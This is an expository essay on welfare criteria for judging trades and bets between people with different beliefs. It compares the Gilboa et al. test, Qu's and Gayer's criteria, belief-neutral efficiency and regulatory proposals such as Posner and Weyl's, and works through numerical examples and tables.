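Gilboa and his co-authors answer that anyone who uses the test must choose the states with care. They admit a tension in assuming that we can identify the states but not people's beliefs. They argue that any comparison of welfare needs some common structure, and that an analyst is more likely to find agreement about what could happen than about how likely it is.

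That is probably true, but people can agree that something is conceivable without thinking it at all likely. Gilboa and his co-authors also imagine the parties to a deal presenting their own list of states to a regulator. The parties would then have a reason to include a state that suits them.

### Keeping what people agree on

*Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu, 2017) addresses this problem by restricting the shared belief. If everyone gives an event the same probability, the shared belief must give it that probability too. Any belief that meets this condition can serve as the shared belief.

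In Qu's example, two risk-neutral people consider buying a pillow for 90 dollars. If it contains goose down, it is a limited edition, and they will resell it for 150 dollars and split the profit. Otherwise they will cut it open to settle a bet on whether it contains ordinary feathers or polyester. The loser will pay the winner 10 dollars and bear the cost of the pillow.

| | Goose down | Feathers | Polyester |
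|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's probability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Person 2's probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Person 1's gain in dollars | +30 | −100 | +10 |
| Person 2's gain in dollars | +30 | +10 | −100 |

Each expects to gain one dollar. The deal passes the 2014 test because both would also expect to gain if the probabilities were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. But a belief can justify the deal only if the probability of goose down is above 0.6, and both people think it is 0.1. At 0.1, their combined expected loss is 75 dollars whatever the other two probabilities are, so the deal fails Qu's test.

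Qu argues that the reason to override people's choices is that their beliefs conflict, which is no reason to override a belief they share. If shared beliefs must be kept, Abigail and Bart's project also fails, because both give state 3 a probability of zero. The same restriction rules out adding a state of eternal bliss to justify a trade.

However, the restriction disappears if people disagree even slightly. If Abigail gave state 3 a probability of 0.001 and Bart gave it 0.002, they would no longer agree on the probability of any event that is neither certain nor impossible by definition. The shared belief could then give state 3 a probability of 1/3, and the project would pass. Qu's test also does not account for agreement about which of two states is more likely. Amy and Bruce's trade passes, although neither thinks state 2 is more likely than state 3.

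### Gains under everyone's beliefs

Gayer and colleagues propose a much stricter criterion, Unanimity Pareto dominance. It requires that everyone involved gain from the trade under their own belief and under each other person's. With n people, this means checking n² expected gains. A trade that passes also benefits them all under any mixture of their beliefs, because expected utility under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected utilities under the original beliefs.

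A conversation between Ann and her father illustrates the idea. If Ann trusts her own probabilities, he says, she must think Bill is making a mistake, and she is taking advantage of it. Someone who trades in good faith should expect the other person to gain as well.

Agnes and Barry's deal passes because either one's beliefs justify it for both of them. In a variant, an entrepreneur called Ada has no money to invest but would have to work sixteen hours a day for three years. An investor called Babbage would put in the million dollars, and they would share the profit equally. They assign the same probabilities to success as Agnes and Barry do.

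Suppose Ada is risk neutral and the work costs her the equivalent of $2.5 million. In millions of dollars, her expected gain is 4.5p − 2.5 and Babbage's is 5.5p − 1, where p is the probability of success.

| Probability of success | Ada's expected gain | Babbage's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (Ada's belief) | 1.55 | 3.95 |
| 0.3 (Babbage's belief) | −1.15 | 0.65 |

Both want the deal, and it passes the 2014 test because Ada's belief justifies it for both. But it fails the unanimity test because Babbage, though glad that Ada is willing to do the work, thinks the deal is bad for her.

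Unlike the 2014 test, the unanimity test ensures that if one trade passes and a further trade from the new position also passes, the two combined pass as well, because everyone gains at each step under the same set of beliefs. Its drawback is that a pessimistic investor's opinion can count against a project that the entrepreneur believes in and the investor wants to fund.

### The pillow bet and belief-neutral efficiency

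The tests so far apply only to trades that everyone involved wants. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, drop this condition. Their planner knows that some people's beliefs are distorted, perhaps by overconfidence, but does not know which beliefs are correct. The planner therefore calculates everybody's expected utility under every mixture of people's beliefs, using the same mixture for everybody each time.

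Their main example, taken from a textbook by David Kreps, is a bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Stiglitz thought the probability was 0.9, and Wilson thought it was 0.1. The loser would pay the winner 100 dollars. They could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would then spend 50 dollars on a new one. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100, or 35 dollars, although together they were certain to lose 50.

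One version of the criterion adds up people's utilities using fixed weights. An allocation is belief-neutral superior to another if its weighted total is at least as high under every mixture of their beliefs and strictly higher under at least one. If Stiglitz and Wilson are risk neutral and have equal weights, betting lowers the total by 50 under every mixture, so not betting is superior. But the ranking depends on the weights. Under Stiglitz's belief, he gains 35 dollars and Wilson loses 85, so the bet raises the total if Stiglitz's share of the weight is above about 0.71. Above that share, the bet still lowers the total under Wilson's belief, so the planner cannot rank the two options.

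The Pareto version does without weights. An allocation is belief-neutral inefficient if, for every mixture, there is an alternative that would make someone better off and nobody worse off under that mixture. It is belief-neutral efficient if there is no such alternative for any mixture. The alternative can be different for each mixture, as it has to be for the pillow bet:

| Probability of a natural filling | Stiglitz's expected gain | Wilson's expected gain | Payments from Wilson to Stiglitz that are better for both |
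|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35 | −85 | 35 to 85 |
| 0.5 | −25 | −25 | −25 to 25 |
| 0.1 | −85 | 35 | −85 to −35 |

A negative payment means that Stiglitz pays Wilson. Not betting, which is a payment of zero, is better for both only if the probability is between 1/3 and 2/3. The bet is inefficient because under every mixture some payment is better for both, although no single payment is better under all of them. Not betting is efficient because, with the pillow intact, any payment helps one of them at the other's expense.

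The 2014 test does not rank betting against abstaining. The bet fails the test because no shared belief justifies it, but abstaining does not dominate betting, since both men want to bet. Gilboa and colleagues accept an incomplete ranking because they do not want to call a change an improvement if the people affected would refuse it.

If a trade only divides fixed resources differently, the planner's choice of beliefs hardly matters. Shared probabilities cancel out of the condition for efficiency, so the same allocations are efficient under any belief that gives every state a positive probability. With ten units between them and square-root utility, Ann and Bill's allocation of (8, 2) and (2, 8) is inefficient under all such beliefs. But in the original story they were risk neutral, so their bet is belief-neutral efficient, because it destroys nothing and neither of them minds the risk.

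Beliefs matter more when they affect what people should produce or destroy. Brunnermeier and colleagues change the pillow story so that Wilson thinks the pillow is poisonous with probability 0.9. Discovering poison would be worth 100 dollars to him, and nobody would replace a poisonous pillow. The bet now lowers the expected total by 35 dollars under Stiglitz's belief and raises it by 85 under Wilson's, so it is neither efficient nor inefficient. The same is true of every other allocation, because cutting the pillow open is best under Wilson's belief and leaving it alone is best under Stiglitz's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such a case.

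The planner may add or remove beliefs given evidence about which are plausible, but must respect statistics that everyone accepts. For example, drivers may all know the average accident rate but each think their own risk is below it, and so not wear seat belts. If the drivers are otherwise alike and the planner weights them equally, the total benefit of seat belts depends only on the average rate. The planner can then conclude that all the drivers should wear seat belts, without knowing which of them are wrong about their own risk.

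### Judging by the worst case

Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2018) ask in *A case for incomplete markets* whether restricting trade between people with different beliefs might benefit society. Gilboa and colleagues describe an early version of Blume and colleagues' criterion, which scores an allocation by the lowest expected utility that any person has under any admissible belief. A planner can also weight people's expected utilities, add them up under each belief, and use the lowest total as the score.

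Unlike the belief-neutral criterion, this gives every allocation a score, so a planner can compare any two. But the comparison is cautious. With equal weights and mixtures of the two beliefs, the score for cutting open the possibly poisonous pillow depends only on Stiglitz's belief, under which they lose 35 dollars. The planner would leave the pillow intact, and Wilson's much larger expected benefit would not count. Amy and Bruce's trade ties with not trading, because the lowest total of their expected utilities is 3.3 either way, in both cases under Amy's belief.

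### Trades that both hedge and speculate

The tests also give different results for trades that combine insurance with a bet. In the earlier example, A moves from (8, 2) to (4, 6) and B moves from (2, 8) to (6, 4). A gives state 1 a probability of 0.4 and B gives it 0.6. The trade passes the 2014 test, and it also passes Qu's test because A and B do not agree on the probability of either state.

The trade fails the unanimity test. A's expected utility rises by 0.29 under A's own belief but falls by 0.08 under B's, and the same is true of B with the beliefs reversed, so each thinks the other is making a mistake. With equal weights, however, the trade is belief-neutral superior to the starting point, because it raises the sum of their utilities from 4.24 to 4.45 in both states, whatever the probabilities. Full insurance at (5, 5) would raise the sum slightly more, to 4.47.

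Gayer and colleagues use the box diagram to explain when the two tests they compare will differ. If a trade towards full insurance makes each person give up units in the state they consider relatively more likely, they can want the trade only for the insurance, and it passes both tests. If each person instead gains units in the state they consider relatively more likely, they may be trading partly because they disagree, and the trade may pass only the 2014 test.

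A different approach is to measure how much of people's risk comes from speculation. *Speculation and Risk Sharing with New Financial Assets* (Simsek 2013) divides the average variance of traders' wealth into two parts: the uninsurable variance, which would remain if everybody agreed, and the speculative variance, which results from their bets. New assets can reduce the uninsurable variance by giving people more ways to hedge, but Simsek proves that they always increase the speculative variance.

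A small example shows how these effects compete. Two traders value a position at its mean minus 0.05 times its variance, as they would with exponential utility and normally distributed wealth. An index has a variance of 1. For each point it rises, trader 1's income rises by two units and trader 2's falls by two. The traders can then trade a new contract that pays the value of the index, which trader 1 expects to be higher than trader 2 does.

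| | Uninsurable variance | Speculative variance | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contract | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| With the contract, forecasts equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the contract, forecasts 0.2 apart | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With the contract, forecasts 0.6 apart | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The price settles halfway between the two traders' forecasts. Each trader ends up with an exposure to the index of ten times the gap between their forecast and the price. When the forecasts are 0.2 apart, trader 1 sells half of their original exposure despite being the optimist. When the forecasts are 0.6 apart, trader 1 buys more exposure, and both traders bear more risk than they did before the contract existed.

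In this example, the trade passes the 2014 test exactly when it lowers their risk. If both expected the index to equal its price, the trade would change neither trader's average wealth, so they would want it only to reduce their risk. Under any other shared forecast, the trade would raise one trader's average wealth by as much as it lowered the other's.

According to Simsek, new assets increase speculation by creating new bets and by amplifying old ones. The amplification can happen even if nobody disagrees about the new asset. Suppose the traders have no income at risk and their forecasts of the index are 0.6 apart, but the only contract available pays the index plus unrelated noise, each with a variance of 1. Each trader takes an exposure of 1.5, so the variance of their wealth is 4.5. If they can also trade a contract on the noise alone, they use it to cancel that risk and double their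 bet on the index, which raises the variance of their wealth to 9.

Simsek finds that when disagreements are large, new assets raise average portfolio risk, and a profit-seeking market maker will choose to introduce assets that do this. An earlier version of the work applied the model to assets linked to the national incomes of the G7 countries. Other economists had recommended these assets as a way to share risk, but Simsek calculated that with reasonable levels of disagreement, they would make people's consumption riskier on average.

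This measure shows how far a market as a whole moves towards or away from insurance, which a test that only passes or fails each trade cannot do. Such tests can also be inconsistent, failing a bet on its own but passing it as part of a larger insurance contract. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* presents a proof that only a policy of never objecting to trades satisfies three conditions, one of which forbids this inconsistency.

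### How the tests compare

Unlike the 2014 test, Qu's test and the unanimity test require an assessor to know people's beliefs, which people might misreport if approval depended on them. Qu concedes that obtaining this information is difficult but warns that a society without it may rely on mistaken beliefs.

The belief-neutral criterion also requires evidence that people's beliefs are distorted. Stiglitz and Wilson might have enjoyed the bet enough to justify the cost of a pillow, and a planner would have to ask them whether they did. In other cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest ruling out other explanations for the trade. For example, many people invest heavily in their own employer or in closely related companies, and they tend to lose money on these investments. People trying to reduce their risk would avoid these shares, and people with useful private information would make money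 on them, so distorted beliefs are a reasonable explanation.

In the table, "yes" means that the trade passes or is better than the starting point. The last two columns use equal weights and all mixtures of the parties' beliefs. Ann and Bill each have square-root utility and start with five units.

| Trade | Any shared belief (2014 test) | Shared belief that keeps agreed probabilities | Everyone's beliefs | Belief-neutral | Worst case |
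|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes and Barry's company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ada and Babbage's company | Yes | Yes | No | No ranking | No |
| A and B's mixture of insurance and betting | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amy and Bruce's trade | Yes | Yes | No | No | Tie |
| Abigail and Bart's project | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Qu's pillow deal | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Stiglitz and Wilson's pillow bet | No | No | No | No | No |
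| Ann and Bill's bet, from (5, 5) to (6, 4) | No | No | No | No | No |
| **What an assessor must know** | Utilities, and that everyone wants the trade | Utilities and beliefs | Utilities and beliefs | Utilities, beliefs, weights, and that some beliefs are distorted | Utilities, weights and the set of admissible beliefs |

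## Whether a bet that both sides want is an improvement

All five tests reject Ann and Bill's bet, although both of them want it and it affects nobody else. By the usual standard in economics, that would be enough to make the bet an improvement. The case that Gilboa and colleagues make for departing from this standard combines three claims:

- No single belief would lead both people to want the bet.
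- Beliefs can be mistaken in a way that tastes cannot.
- An agreement carries less weight when it rests on reasons that cannot all be right.

The claim about a single belief follows from the definition of a bet, at least for people who maximise expected utility. But it matters for welfare only if beliefs differ from tastes in some important way. Otherwise, whether Ann and Bill would bet if they had the same probabilities is as irrelevant as whether the fruit traders would swap if they liked the same fruit.

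### Bets that inform other people

A common defence of speculation is that it makes prices more informative. Posner and Weyl (2012), in *An FDA for Financial Innovation*, want the US government to restrict speculation, but they partly accept this defence. Someone who buys Facebook shares is betting on the company's earnings, and such bets help direct money towards businesses with good ideas. Speculators who store a crop because they expect a shortage spread the supply more evenly over the year. Bets like these do more than move money between two people, so they might be justified even when judged by a single shared belief, once we count everyone who benefits.

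Posner and Weyl argue that information is valuable only if somebody can use it to make a better decision. They mention a cable between Chicago and New York that cost 300 million dollars and cut communication times by three milliseconds. It was profitable for traders, but farmers don't choose between corn and wheat quickly enough to benefit from it. They are also sceptical about credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults on a bond, because the price of the bond already shows how likely investors think a default is.

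Posner and Weyl apply the same reasoning to prediction markets, in which people bet on public events. These markets may forecast elections much better than polls, but they also let people gamble, and Posner and Weyl are unsure whether the benefits outweigh the harms. They think there may be a strong case for markets on politics or international affairs, but markets on the lives of celebrities seem unlikely to help anyone plan.

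In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) thinks critics underestimate many existing markets in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price. He thinks these markets do a lot to inform prices and help people reduce risk.

How much outsiders can learn from a bet depends on what the bettors know. Ann and Bill may each know something about oil, but Alice and Bob, the policymakers who read the panel's report, have no private information, so outsiders would learn only how the two respond to a public report. Even when a bet is informative, most of the benefit may go to people other than the bettors. That is a good reason to allow the bet, but it does not show that the bettors are better off.

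### Whether beliefs differ from tastes

Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from people's choices, and on a strict reading they only describe those choices. Ann's probability of 2/3 for expensive oil, on that reading, describes how she chooses, and it conflicts with Bill's probability no more than liking apples conflicts with liking bananas.

Gilboa and colleagues consider this view coherent but note that Savage's theory doesn't require it. His construction also lets us read probabilities as a ranking of events by how likely they are, as economists usually do. They let new information change people's probabilities while holding their utilities fixed. People also ask experts for advice about probabilities, though not about their own tastes. Someone thinking of retiring to Greenland in twenty years might ask a climate scientist how warm it will be, and would value the answer because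 it is more than a report of the scientist's preferences.

Duffie's objection is that choices alone cannot separate beliefs from tastes. Ann ranks her options by ⅔u(x₁) + ⅓u(x₂), where x₁ is what she gets if oil is expensive and x₂ is what she gets otherwise. We can also write this as

⅓ × 2u(x₁) + ⅔ × ½u(x₂).

On this reading, Ann agrees with Bill that expensive oil has a probability of 1/3, but money is worth four times as much to her when oil is expensive as when it is cheap. This description predicts the same choices as the one in which they disagree about the probability. Any disagreement can be redescribed this way if the two people consider the same events impossible. Ann's response to news doesn't show which description is right either, because under Bayes' rule the news multiplies her odds by the same factor in both.

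Duffie also shows that a difference in beliefs can look exactly like a need for insurance. Suppose the traders value a position at its mean minus 0.05 times its variance, and an index has a variance of 1. A trader whose forecast of the index is 0.6 higher than the other's will behave exactly like someone who accepts the lower forecast but already stands to lose six units for every point the index rises. Duffie asks whether a regulator should make the trader prove that this exposure exists. The trader could reply that the risk lies in their preferences and so would not appear on a balance sheet.

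Duffie adds that a rule against trading on beliefs would treat very similar people differently. If Ann's utility in each state is a fixed multiple of the same function, we can reinterpret the multiples as probabilities, and the rule might stop her from trading. If her utility departs slightly from this pattern, that reinterpretation is no longer possible, and the rule would let her trade. He sees no reason for policy to change abruptly at that point.

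These objections are strong against inferring people's motives from their trades, but weaker against the distinction itself, because we have other evidence. Ann can tell us why she wants the bet, and we can check whether she uses much oil. But Gilboa and colleagues' test doesn't avoid the problem, because it starts from people's utility functions. If we accept that Ann values money more when oil is expensive, a shared belief of 1/3 justifies a small bet for her, and would also justify it for Bill if he found some advantage in taking the other side. The test's result therefore depends on which utility functions the assessor accepts.

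It is also hard to say what makes a belief wrong. If Ann is certain that oil will be expensive and it turns out to be cheap, she was mistaken, but if she gave that outcome a probability of 2/3, cheap oil does not show that she was wrong. A long record of forecasts could show that she is badly calibrated, but many bets concern events that happen only once. Gilboa and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to interpret probabilities in such cases. They compare traders to statisticians who believe that some true process generates the data but disagree about what it is. On that view, at least one of Ann and Bill is wrong, even if nobody ever finds out which.

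### When people differ only in how they update

Alice and Bob are a harder case, because neither breaks Bayes' rule for events. They differ only in how they measure distance from their shared prior, and the panel's report gives no reason to prefer either measure. Their disagreement looks more like a difference in taste than Ann and Bill's does.

Even so, their beliefs are incompatible. The panel said that one of its two models was the true distribution, and Alice adopted one model and Bob the other. If the panel is right, exactly one of them has the correct probabilities.

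Gilboa and colleagues sometimes make the stronger claim that at least one person must have made a mistake in reasoning. But Alice and Bob may each have applied a reasonable rule correctly, even though one of them happened to choose the wrong model. The case against their bet therefore has to rest on the conflict between their beliefs, not on either of them being irrational.

Alice might also ask why she should trust her own measure. If she thinks the choice of measure is arbitrary, she has little reason to stake money on it, and might prefer to keep both models in mind and refuse the bet. If she thinks her measure is more likely to pick out the true model, then she and Bob differ in their beliefs after all, and a long series of similar reports could test their disagreement.

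### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Gilboa uses a duel to illustrate the third claim in *A Step Toward More Responsible Trade in Financial Markets* (Global Network for Advanced Management). Two men are each convinced that they are the better shot, so both want to fight. They agree to fight only because they disagree both about who will win and about who should win.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). In his main example, an international organisation will pay for a bridge between a poor country and a richer neighbour if the poor country's population agrees, and everyone there wants it. One group expects the bridge to bring in foreign products and people that will end a way of life they consider backward. The other group loves that way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience.

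Mongin argues that the organisation should not treat this agreement as a reason to build. An outside observer needs reasons for thinking one option better than another, and people's preference for it is not enough, because a preference may reflect a passing taste or a failure to consider the consequences. If the observer may rely only on people's preferences and their reasons for them, the judgement must rest on the reasons, and here the groups' reasons conflict. The observer might still decide that the bridge is a good idea, but only by siding with one of the groups.

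This argument does not extend to every agreement between people with different reasons. Alice and Bob swap fruit because Alice wants an apple and Bob wants a banana. An observer can accept both of these reasons because they don't conflict, but nobody can accept both Ann's and Bill's reasons for betting, since they contradict each other.

Mongin goes further than the case against betting requires. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but both support the bridge because each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes. Mongin says this agreement is spurious too, although nobody is wrong about the facts. Many political compromises are of this kind, and someone who values them can reject his conclusion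 here and still accept that a bet based on conflicting beliefs is not an improvement.

### Whether people are entitled to bet

Duffie's first challenge concerns two investors who both know they are trading only because their beliefs differ. They understand that no single set of probabilities would give both an expected gain, and they want to trade anyway. Duffie asks why society should stop them if the trade harms nobody else. He is more persuaded by the principle that a change is good if everyone affected wants it than by any principle that would rule out their trade.

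He also asks whether the answer should change if society thinks one of the investors is right. Someone who expects a bubble to burst can profit from this view only by trading with people who expect prices to hold up. A rule against trading on beliefs would therefore restrict people with unpopular opinions, including those who turn out to be right. He is more open to restrictions when a gambling addiction has a demonstrable neurological basis.

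Posner and Weyl reply that people gamble mainly because they have foolish beliefs about their chances, are addicted, or enjoy it. Only enjoyment counts in favour of gambling, and they think casinos provide more of it than financial markets do, at less risk. This may describe many gamblers, but it does not answer Duffie, whose investors are neither confused nor addicted. Posner and Weyl also say that when a buyer who values a share at 110 dollars and a seller who values it at 100 agree on 105, the sale cannot be an improvement even before the outcome is known, unless one of them likes risk or the seller needs cash. That is true only if we judge both of them by the same belief, and whether we should do so is the point in dispute.

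People can have the right to make a decision even if the decision isn't good, and recognizing this resolves part of the disagreement. Mongin makes this distinction about voting. Voters may unanimously elect a president for tactical reasons even though some of them prefer another candidate. The election is legitimate because the voters had the authority to decide, but it does not show that everyone thought the winner was best. Ann and Bill may likewise have the right to bet even if the bet is not an improvement, so someone can oppose a ban on such bets while agreeing with Gilboa and his co-authors about welfare.

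### Why a group cannot simply respect every agreement

Social choice theory gives a separate reason to doubt that every unanimous preference should count. In 1955, Harsanyi assumed that a society and its members all maximise expected utility using the same known probabilities. He showed that if the society respects its members' unanimous preferences, its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, found that this result does not extend to people with different beliefs.

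Suppose person 1 prefers policy c and person 2 prefers policy d. Person 1 gives some event a probability of 0.7, and person 2 gives it 0.3. If the plan is to adopt c when the event occurs and d when it does not, each person thinks their preferred policy has a 70 per cent chance. Both therefore prefer this plan to any lottery between c and d in which they agree that the chance of c is between 30 and 70 per cent.

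Suppose society has its own probabilities and utilities and adopts every strict preference that both people share. Society cannot be indifferent between c and d, because it would then be indifferent between the plan and the lotteries. If it prefers c, it must give the event a probability of at least 0.7 to rank the plan above all those lotteries.

But suppose there is also a prize that both people want. Both would rather have an agreed chance of more than 70 per cent of winning it than win it only if the event occurs. To share this preference, society must give the event a probability of at most 0.7. Society's probability is therefore exactly 0.7, the same as person 1's. If society prefers d, similar steps show that its probability is exactly 0.3, so it cannot compromise between the two beliefs in either case.

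To solve this, Gilboa and Schmeidler, with Dov Samet, proposed in 2004 that society has to respect a unanimous preference only if people agree on the probabilities that matter for the choice. This requirement covers the choice between lotteries with agreed chances but not the choice between the plan and a lottery. Society can then average both people's utilities and their probabilities, so it could give the event a probability of 0.5.

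Gilboa and colleagues think such averages suit decisions a country has to make as a whole, such as whether to build nuclear power plants or go to war. Nobody has to make a collective decision about Ann and Bill's bet, so the 2014 criterion does not need to rank every option. Unlike the 2004 condition, the 2014 criterion applies even when people disagree about the relevant probabilities, as Agnes and Barry do.

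Mongin gives an example in which even agreement about probabilities is misleading. Two people each draw a ball from the same urn, in which 10 per cent of the balls are white, and put it back afterwards. Each sees only their own ball. Both report a 10 per cent chance that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who had drawn a black ball would have said 90 per cent, so an observer can tell that both drew white. The number of white balls is therefore two, which is certainly even, but averaging their probabilities would give only a 10 per cent chance of an even number.

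The problem arises because the two people have not shared their private information. If they heard each other's reports, each would work out what the other had drawn, much as in Aumann's theorem. The example shows why it is risky to average opinions without asking what information they are based on, but it does not apply to people like Alice and Bob, who have seen only the same public report.

### Screening financial products

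Posner and Weyl propose that companies should need a government agency's approval to sell a new financial product, just as they need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration to sell a new drug. The agency would estimate how many people would use the product for insurance and how much they would gain. It would compare this with the harm from speculation, including trade based on disagreement and trade meant to avoid taxes or regulations. If the comparison were inconclusive, the agency would consider other effects, such as whether the product helped businesses raise money. Existing products could stay on the market.

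They draw on an old rule about life insurance. In eighteenth-century England, people gambled by buying policies on the lives of politicians and other celebrities. The law responded by requiring buyers to have an insurable interest, meaning that the death would cause them a loss. A regulator can apply this rule to other contracts by looking at what the buyer already owns, since the same contract on the price of wheat may be insurance for a farmer and a bet for somebody else.

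One of Posner and Weyl's examples is a contract of the kind Simsek studied, linked to the national incomes of the G7 countries. Stefano Athanasoulis and Robert Shiller calculated that the insurance would be worth about 400 dollars to each American. Posner and Weyl report that Simsek's estimates of disagreement, taken from professional forecasters, implied that speculation would cost thousands of dollars per person. They still call the contract a close case, because it might provide useful information and help governments raise money. The agency they propose would have to weigh a fairly precise estimate of one benefit against much vaguer estimates of others.

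Cochrane (2012), in *FDA for financial innovation*, objects that this agency would lack the clear definition of success and the randomised trials that drug regulators have. A drug either helps patients without serious side effects or does not, and regulators can use trials to find out. The 2014 criterion defines betting more clearly, but it applies to a particular trade between particular people. Regulators cannot use it to classify a product before anyone has bought it, because some buyers will use the product for insurance and others to bet.

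Duffie's last challenge is that regulators often cannot tell why people trade. His example is market makers, firms that stand ready to buy from or sell to their clients. If a client wants to sell shares because they expect the price to fall, the market maker will buy only at a price low enough to offer an expected profit. That is speculation, but it lets the client trade immediately. US law bans banks from purely speculative trading but allows them to make markets and hedge, and Duffie doubts that officials can reliably tell these activities apart. Doing so would be even harder on an exchange where a computer matches orders from anonymous traders.

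Crès and Tvede (2018) prove a theorem that favours a policy of never objecting to trades. In *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, they illustrate a related problem by adding two people to Ann and Bill's story. Cai shares Ann's belief and will be poor if oil is cheap. Djal shares Bill's belief and will be poor if oil is expensive. Ann can insure Cai, and Bill can insure Djal. Each trade is between people who agree, so a regulator has no reason to object to either. But if both trades take place, all four end up with exactly what they would have had if Ann had bet with Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other.

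The 2014 criterion approves the two insurance contracts separately but not together, because Ann gains on average only if expensive oil is more likely than not, and Bill only if it is less likely than not. Crès and Tvede consider this inconsistent. One reply is that bringing the four people together lets Cai and Djal insure each other, so neither Ann nor Bill has to take on any risk. This might justify judging the combined trade differently, but it does not help a regulator who sees only one of the contracts.

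A tax on financial transactions would discourage bets without anyone having to judge each trade. Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1989 that the inefficiency such a tax causes might not be very troubling, because some of the trades it discourages rest only on different beliefs. But Posner and Weyl point out that the tax would also make insurance more expensive.

### Trading with other people's money

Gilboa and colleagues take no position on whether governments should regulate financial markets. They claim only to have weakened one argument for leaving markets alone, that complete and free markets lead to efficient allocations. If bets are the only way to improve on an allocation by the usual standard, that improvement is a poor reason to create a market for them. They are cautious about recommending policies because their model leaves out many practical problems, such as products that buyers do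 not understand.

They do describe how a regulator might use their criterion. Suppose a pension fund and an investment bank want to make a large trade. The two institutions would submit a list of possible states, what each would have in every state before and after the trade, and one belief under which neither would lose. They would not have to show that this belief was accurate. The regulator would specify the range of acceptable utility functions, perhaps requiring the pension fund to be more cautious than the bank.

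Gilboa and his co-authors find the case for such restrictions strongest when institutions manage other people's money. Someone might argue that Ann is entitled to act on her beliefs, just as she is entitled to her tastes. Gilboa and his co-authors cannot imagine anyone defending a pension fund this way if it earned its members half the market return because its managers had adopted unusually optimistic beliefs. The members would bear the loss, though they may not have shared the managers' beliefs or known that the fund was betting on those beliefs.
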